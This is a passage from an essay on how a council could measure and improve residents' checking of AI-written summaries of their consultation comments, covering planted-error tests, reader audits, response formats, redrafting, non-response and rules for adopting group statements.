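Asking a second time is much worse at exposing people who approve everything, because they will approve again. Even if each person's two answers were independent, two approvals in the lenient check would only raise the chance that a summary is faithful from 83% to 85%. The answers probably aren't independent, because a person who overlooked the missing bus once will probably overlook it again. The first approval may also have moved their view towards the summary, as happened to the Swedish tablet users who accepted false answers.

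A better way to repeat the check would be to ask Ruth for her views again before showing her anything. She might write, "Fine, as long as the number 9 still runs," and the council could compare that with the summary she approved. Her new answer would still not be fully independent of the summary, and if she had changed her mind, that would look like an error by the model. The council could tell the two apart by comparing both the summary and her new answer with her original comment.

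### Using readers and predictions

Someone other than Ruth can compare her comment with the summary. If trained readers did this for 250 randomly chosen summaries without knowing which residents had approved, the council could estimate *f* to within about 5 points. That is more precise than the lenient check can be with 1,000 residents, and it doesn't require the formula. The readers would also find some unfaithful summaries that residents had approved, which would give an estimate of *b* for the model's real errors.

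Readers see only what the writer wrote, so they can't tell when a comment fails to express what its writer meant. They may also disagree about whether an omission matters. To find out how often they do, the council would need to give some summaries to at least two readers. Röttger and colleagues' blind readers had a different task, which was to judge the impression each text gave of its writer.

Replacing the readers with a model is risky. In a test by Parekh and colleagues, the model's success rate fell to 2.8% when it received a large batch of documents, and it reported errors that did not exist. They recommend using small batches and checking every reported error against the source text.

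The council's prediction test, in which readers of either the comments or the summaries guess how residents answered a few concrete questions beforehand, can also measure fidelity. The model must not see those answers, and a third group should guess them from nothing except the overall results for the town. In an invented example, the third group is right 60% of the time, the readers of summaries 75%, and the readers of comments 85%. The summaries then preserve

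(75 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 60%

of the improvement that the comments make possible. Without the third group, 75% might look like a good result even if most of it came from knowing how the town usually answers.

Shang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both tested AI predictions, but the models worked from people's messages or chats instead of a summary. In Shang and colleagues' study, employees rated themselves on 92 statements about how they communicate before seeing the AI's ratings. On a five-point scale, the two ratings matched exactly 23.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The AI was better at identifying which traits were stronger and weaker in each person, with an average correlation of 0.39. Although few ratings matched exactly, participants generally described their profiles as meaningful and insightful, and one considered the AI's assessment better than their own.

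Yun and colleagues' model predicted answers to the 57 questions in the values survey. On a six-point scale, it was exactly right 30.1% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing, and within one point 63.6% of the time. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a chart of topics from their chats was accurate, although it is easier to identify what someone talked about than what they value.

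Both studies also show why the council has to record people's answers first. Shang and colleagues' participants moved towards the AI's rating in 73 of 411 reviews, adopting it in 31 and choosing a middle position in 42. The researchers think many had judged themselves wrongly, which is plausible because the AI showed them examples from their own messages. But persuasion could produce the same movement. In Yun and colleagues' study, one participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The AI gave him 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading its explanation, he said it was "really true" and that he just didn't think about it. Yun and colleagues see this as an example of people trusting a machine too readily.

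A prediction test's main weakness is that it covers only the questions asked. If the council asked about traffic and school safety, readers of Ruth's summary would do well, and they would fail only on a question about the bus. Staff should therefore base the questions on what residents wrote and include what would change their minds. Some people will also answer differently a week later for no clear reason, and no reader can predict those answers.

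### The ethics of false summaries

Planting errors means deceiving people about their own views, at least for a few minutes. Researchers usually debrief participants afterwards by explaining the deception. Wu gave participants a written explanation before the code they needed to claim their payment. They could withdraw their data and still be paid, but nobody did. Wu considers the risk minimal, which is reasonable when the deception is about which of two chatbot answers somebody preferred.

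It is harder to say this about political views, because in the Swedish experiments people's answers were still closer to the false ones a week later. If the council deliberately gave Ruth a summary that left out the bus, she might care less about the bus during a consultation that could take it away. The council, unlike the researchers, is also a party to the decision.

A debriefing therefore has to correct the specific mistake. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), researchers showed some participants made-up answers, such as that lawyers can sometimes bend the truth to protect clients. They explained afterwards that the study was about how people see an AI's refusals, and that the answers had been prepared in advance. Ruth would need more than an explanation of the purpose. The council should show her the comment she wrote, mark what it had changed in the summary, and ask her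 to check a corrected version. It should also delete any approval she gave the false summary. It would have to do this straight away, so it couldn't test whether the same people still accepted the false summary days later.

The council could avoid most of the deception by telling everyone beforehand that some summaries contain deliberate mistakes. People would then read more carefully, so if only the test group saw the notice, the council would underestimate *b* for everybody else. If every resident sees the notice in every consultation, the estimate applies to all of them. However, some residents may resent the test, and others may mistake a real error for a planted one and not report it.

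Swapping summaries creates a privacy problem. A faithful summary of Ruth's comment would mention a mother at the far end of Mill Lane who can't walk to the next bus stop, and a neighbour would know who that was. Removing the detail would protect her but make the summary more generic and so easier for anyone to accept.

Some planted errors could hurt people. The religious participant in the values-card trial had called abortion murder, and a planted card that showed her as supporting abortion could upset her badly. Leaving out a person's view is usually less distressing than reversing it, and is also closer to the mistakes the council needs to know about.

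Leaving the check untested also does harm, because people then approve false accounts that nobody corrects, as 160 residents do in the lenient example. The council could start with the audit by trained readers, which deceives no one, and plant errors only in a separate trial with volunteers who comment on a proposal it has already decided. The volunteers' views could shift without affecting the decision, though with nothing at stake they might read less carefully than Ruth.

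## Corrections, refusals, silence and the decision to adopt

The council can lower its false acceptance rate by asking Ruth to do something harder than press yes. Each format in the table deals with a particular weakness of the yes-or-no question. The times are rough estimates for a summary of one short comment.

| What the person does | Weakness it addresses | Time it takes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
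| Answers yes or no | None | Seconds | People often accept altered answers |
| Gives a rating | A yes can hide lukewarm approval | Seconds | People gave middling ratings even to answers based on random values |
| Edits the draft | The person can't fix a mistake | Seconds to accept, minutes to edit | Writers left most drafts unchanged |
| Chooses between two drafts | The habit of saying yes | Time to read a second draft | Mostly tests of preference |
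| Chooses between the draft and her own words | The draft has no competitor | Seconds, if she has already written something | Most writers chose the draft |
| Approves each clause beside the source | People skim or misremember | A minute or more | A small study of linked text found a large gain |
| Says what is missing or wrong | Omissions are hard to notice, and a yes ends the task | A minute or more | Apparently untested on summaries of people's own views |

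A rating lets Ruth give the summary lukewarm approval. But if she gives it 3 out of 5, the council still has to ask whether she objects to its tone or to the fact that it leaves out the bus.

Free editing lets her change anything, but a finished draft gives people little reason to start, as Röttger and colleagues found, and those who do edit may leave the mistake in. Editing is still worth offering to people who notice a mistake, and the council would learn from their edits what the model got wrong.

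If the council shows two drafts, one with Ruth's condition and one without, the habit of saying yes doesn't favour either. People who miss the difference should split about evenly, as long as the drafts are equally well written and appear in random order. If 60% choose the draft with the condition, about 20% noticed it and the rest guessed. With two ordinary drafts, the choice shows only which one people think is better, so the form also needs a "neither" button.

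Ruth has already written her comment, so choosing between it and the summary would take her almost no time. This lets her reject a bad summary, but it probably won't catch many mistakes, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study usually chose the AI paragraph over their own, even when the model had made up their reasons.

### Checking a summary against its source

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested summaries whose phrases link to the passages they are based on. Twenty people answered questions about patients' medical notes, with each note and its AI summary side by side. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Some summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4. On questions about those mistakes, people were right 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without them. They also answered faster with the links.

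The 12.5% is a warning for the council, because people had the source in front of them and still missed most of the mistakes. But the researchers had made the questions tricky, and the notes were full of medical terms. Ruth would find her own three sentences much easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies, with 731 people, that fit this result. In those studies, explanations made people rely less on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves.

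The mistakes in the medical summaries were contradictions and unsupported additions, so links may help less with omissions. To help readers find omissions, the software lets them hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. If Ruth's remark about the council never moving a bus route back stayed unhighlighted, she could see at once that the summary had dropped it. But the model might link "supports closing Mill Lane" to her whole first sentence, and the highlighting would then wrongly suggest that the summary includes her condition. Medical experts checked 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

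Checking every link is slow. The experts typically took 10 to 25 minutes for each pair of texts, a summary of about 150 words and a source of about 300. Ruth might need a minute to check one proposal, but twelve minutes to check twelve. The study did not ask anyone to approve the clauses one at a time. A separate button for each clause might make her look at each one, or she might press them all without looking.

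The question "What is missing or wrong?" prompts people to look for omissions. It also implies there is a fault, so people can't approve the summary simply by agreeing with the question. A tired resident can still write "nothing", and an obliging one might invent a fault, which would lower approval of faithful summaries. "Did you set any conditions, and does the summary include them?" would probably work better for Ruth, because she would know what to look for.

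### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Some researchers try to stop people from accepting AI advice automatically by making them think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it chose the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

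| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Choice, request or wait required first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The obstacles helped people avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The second row combines the three designs. The researchers found no significant difference between them, so making a choice first may be no better than waiting 30 seconds. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most clearly. People who enjoy such work less did not improve significantly on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement.

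Participants also found the designs with obstacles more complex, and they resisted wrong suggestions best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. If the council chose a format based on resident satisfaction, it could easily reject the one that helps residents catch the most mistakes.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports a larger benefit from answering first. In its experiment, 130 people attempted two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. Those who could try each puzzle alone before consulting ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who could consult it immediately and 33.0% for those who had no access to it. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and the people who could try first consulted it about twice as often. They therefore made more use of good advice, and might also have accepted more bad advice.

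Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants gave their own independent judgement and the AI's advice roughly equal weight in their final estimates. The AI's advice had more influence under time pressure.

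Reading order may matter too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, such as a camera and a dog leash. The summaries changed people's opinions more when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. The study used strangers' product reviews, not participants' own comments, but the change is so easy that the council might as well show Ruth her own comment first, with the summary underneath.

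It could also ask her the concrete question about rerouting the number 9 before the summary appears, so that she has a specific answer to compare with it. Answering might take her ten seconds. The experiments with meals and puzzles suggest that this could help a little, but nobody in them was checking an account of their own views.

### Redrafting after a refusal

If Ruth presses no, the model can try again, and a council that wants a high approval rate may let it continue until she says yes. Suppose each new draft still leaves out her condition, and she has a 50% chance of accepting it each time. The chance that she accepts a faulty draft within three rounds is

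1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

Even in the strict check, where people accept only 20% of unfaithful summaries, three rounds would raise that chance to 49%.

In practice, some redrafts would fix the mistake. Suppose half of them do, and residents accept every correct draft. Out of 100 residents who start with a faulty summary, about 66 would approve a faulty one within three rounds, 31 would approve a correct one, and 3 would still refuse. If the council had stopped after one round, 50 would have approved a faulty summary and 50 would have refused. The two extra rounds therefore add about 31 approvals of correct summaries and 16 approvals of faulty ones.

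A resident who has spotted one mistake may be more alert the next time, which would improve these figures, but she may also be less patient. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made mediation cheaper without reducing the effort required of participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the values-card interview, a refusal did not lead to a new draft.

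The council could allow one redraft, and ask Ruth what is wrong before the model writes it. If she refuses again, the council should use her own comment. An officer could read 100 comments of that length in about an hour, and a model combining everyone's views can work from the comment as easily as from a summary. The council should also publish the first-round approval rate, because the final rate would be high after enough rounds even if the model were bad.

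One person's own words can't replace a group statement that someone refuses, and refusing can also be a tactic. The Habermas Machine's statements moved towards the minority after the critiques, so a resident who knew this could exaggerate her objection to move the text closer to her view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that people might learn to manipulate such a system through repeated use, and asks whether they would take part in good faith if the outcome had real political stakes. This is another reason to limit the rounds and publish any remaining disagreement alongside the statement.

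### People who never reply

Suppose the council invites 1,000 residents to check a text, 600 reply, and 540 approve. The council can truthfully report that 90% of those who replied approved. But approval among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 400 who didn't reply would have approved, to 94%, if all of them would have.

Some people stay silent because they trust the council, some because they never saw the email, and some because they disliked the text but had no time to explain why. More than half of the Canadian officials and experts who received their interview transcripts never replied, though they were busy and presumably had no trouble reading. If the council writes "we will assume you agree unless we hear from you", it would count everyone who stays silent as agreeing and report 94% approval.

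A small follow-up would narrow the range considerably. If officers phoned a random 50 of the 400 and 30 approved, the estimate would be 60% for the silent group and 78% for everyone. Allowing for chance, the true figure for everyone would probably lie between about 73% and 83%. This only works if nearly all 50 answer, so officers should keep calling the same 50 people rather than replace those who don't pick up. People may also be more polite on the phone.

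When a summary covers one person's comment, the council can decide what to do about each resident who doesn't reply, so it doesn't need an estimate. The safest rule is to mark the summary as unchecked and keep the original comment attached to it.

### Rules for adopting a group statement

The council should set its rules before it sees any answers. The simplest rule is an overall threshold, such as 80% approval, but the council has to specify whether that means 80% of those who reply or 80% of everyone invited. With the figures above, the statement passes only under the first definition.

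Many organisers would add a minimum turnout, but this can let objectors block a statement by staying silent. Suppose at least 600 of the 1,000 residents must reply. If 560 approve and 40 object, the statement passes with 93% approval. If the 40 objectors don't reply, turnout is only 560 and the statement fails. The council can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of approvals, such as 500, instead of a minimum number of replies.

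Because an overall figure can hide an outvoted minority, the council could also require a certain level of approval in each opinion group. This protects the bus users, but the rule is unreliable when groups are small. Suppose the town has six groups of ten people, and each person independently has an 80% chance of approving a statement. If the rule requires 70% approval in every group, the statement would fail in at least one group about 54% of the time by chance. A lower threshold would reduce this problem. The council could also treat a failure as a reason to talk to the group instead of an automatic veto, although the group would then have less power.

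Recording dissent works for a group of any size. The council would publish the statement with the number of people who refused it and a short account of their reasons, preferably in their own words. Ninety bus users can't stop the statement this way, but its readers will know that the town wasn't unanimous. The council also needs to explain how it used the answers. Nevedal and colleagues suggest that reviewers of qualitative research ask when, how and with whom member checking took place, and how the researchers incorporated its results. Readers of the council's report would want the same information.

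The council can easily give Ruth the right to withdraw her own summary, because it can delete the summary. But if a model has already merged her comment into a statement for the town, deleting the comment doesn't change the statement. The council would have to generate the statement again without her comment, and the new version might be much the same if other people wrote similar things.

### Who settles a disagreement

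Ruth may say that the summary gets her wrong while an officer thinks it is accurate. Morse and Becker wanted the researcher's account to prevail over the participant's, but they were writing about a researcher's analysis. This summary is presented as what Ruth thinks, and she knows that better than the officer does. If she wants to add something new, the council can date it and record it as a later comment. If the council can't accept her version, perhaps because she accuses a named neighbour of a crime, it can leave the passage out, but it shouldn't publish a version she has rejected and call it her view.

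No resident has that kind of authority over a statement for the whole town. The council shouldn't have the final say either, since it may want the statement to support a plan it already favours. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes a procedure for such disputes. Participants can flag any clause that misrepresents what they contributed and explain why in up to 100 words. Each person normally gets three challenges per round, and people with less common views get more. The system offers two or three other wordings, and human facilitators handle unresolved challenges. The target for reviewing a challenge is four hours.

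In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were the core of their argument. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a new wording that the system has written, so a single person can get such an omission corrected.

The veto rules are less favourable to small groups. Facilitators can block any text if they document their reasons, while participants need the support of, for example, 20% of those taking part even to force a reconsideration. The 12 people in the example are 6% of the participants and would need at least 28 others to join them. Facilitators employed by the council would also have more power than the residents whose complaints they judge, so an outside body should appoint them.

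Zaghouani has not tested the procedure. He estimates that facilitators would need 30 minutes to review a process with 500 people and four hours for one with 5,000, which seems optimistic. If one in ten of the 5,000 made one challenge and facilitators spent two minutes on each, the review would take nearly 17 hours. Facilitators could meet his four-hour estimate only if the software resolved most disputes itself.

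### Why approval may not be enough

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to relying on participants' approval after the fact. They argue that a democracy must give people with conflicting interests a reason to accept decisions that go against them. After a majority vote, the losers can see how everyone's votes produced the result. Nobody can inspect how a language model turned the comments into the group's statement, and running it again might produce a different one, so residents who lose out can reasonably ask why they should accept the statement.

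Lazar and Manuali also question how much approval proves about the text. They suggest that people may approve a generated statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement, and that participants would be more critical if more were at stake. They also say that approval was incomplete even in an experiment, because 16% of people in *Generative Social Choice* saw a significant divergence between the statements and the inputs behind them. That misreads the result, because the raters had not written the inputs, and all but one of the 16 still chose "well" or "very well". But the argument about vagueness doesn't depend on this figure.

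Their objection applies most clearly when the generated text settles the matter. If councillors vote on Mill Lane and only use the statement as background, residents can still see who voted for the closure and vote them out. Lazar and Manuali accept that models could help officials handle large numbers of public submissions and help citizens find and understand information. But they think a model's summary would have to meet a higher standard than a civil servant's, because an official can be held responsible for a mistake and different officials' biases partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in every summary. They add that if people can easily challenge a summary's accuracy, the side it disfavours has a reason to reject any decision the council bases on it.

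Zaghouani thinks a procedure like his can answer such criticisms. He concedes that it could become just for show if the institution doesn't act on the challenges, and says such systems are inappropriate where participants have no real influence over the outcome. A better form won't make the Mill Lane consultation legitimate if the council has already ordered the bollards.

Even a weak check still has some value. In the lenient check, residents rejected 40 of the 200 unfaithful summaries. Without a check, all 200 would have gone into the record. People probably also catch a larger share of gross errors, such as a summary that says Ruth opposes the closure outright. The check also gives her a veto over what the council reports as her view, which she may want even if she never uses it.

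The council could use the approvals against the people who gave them. Ruth's approval does her little harm if it only means that she had a chance to object, but it does more if an officer answers her complaint about the rerouted bus by saying that she approved the summary. The council should therefore keep her comment on file, let her withdraw her approval at any time, and reread the comment when a decision depends on it.
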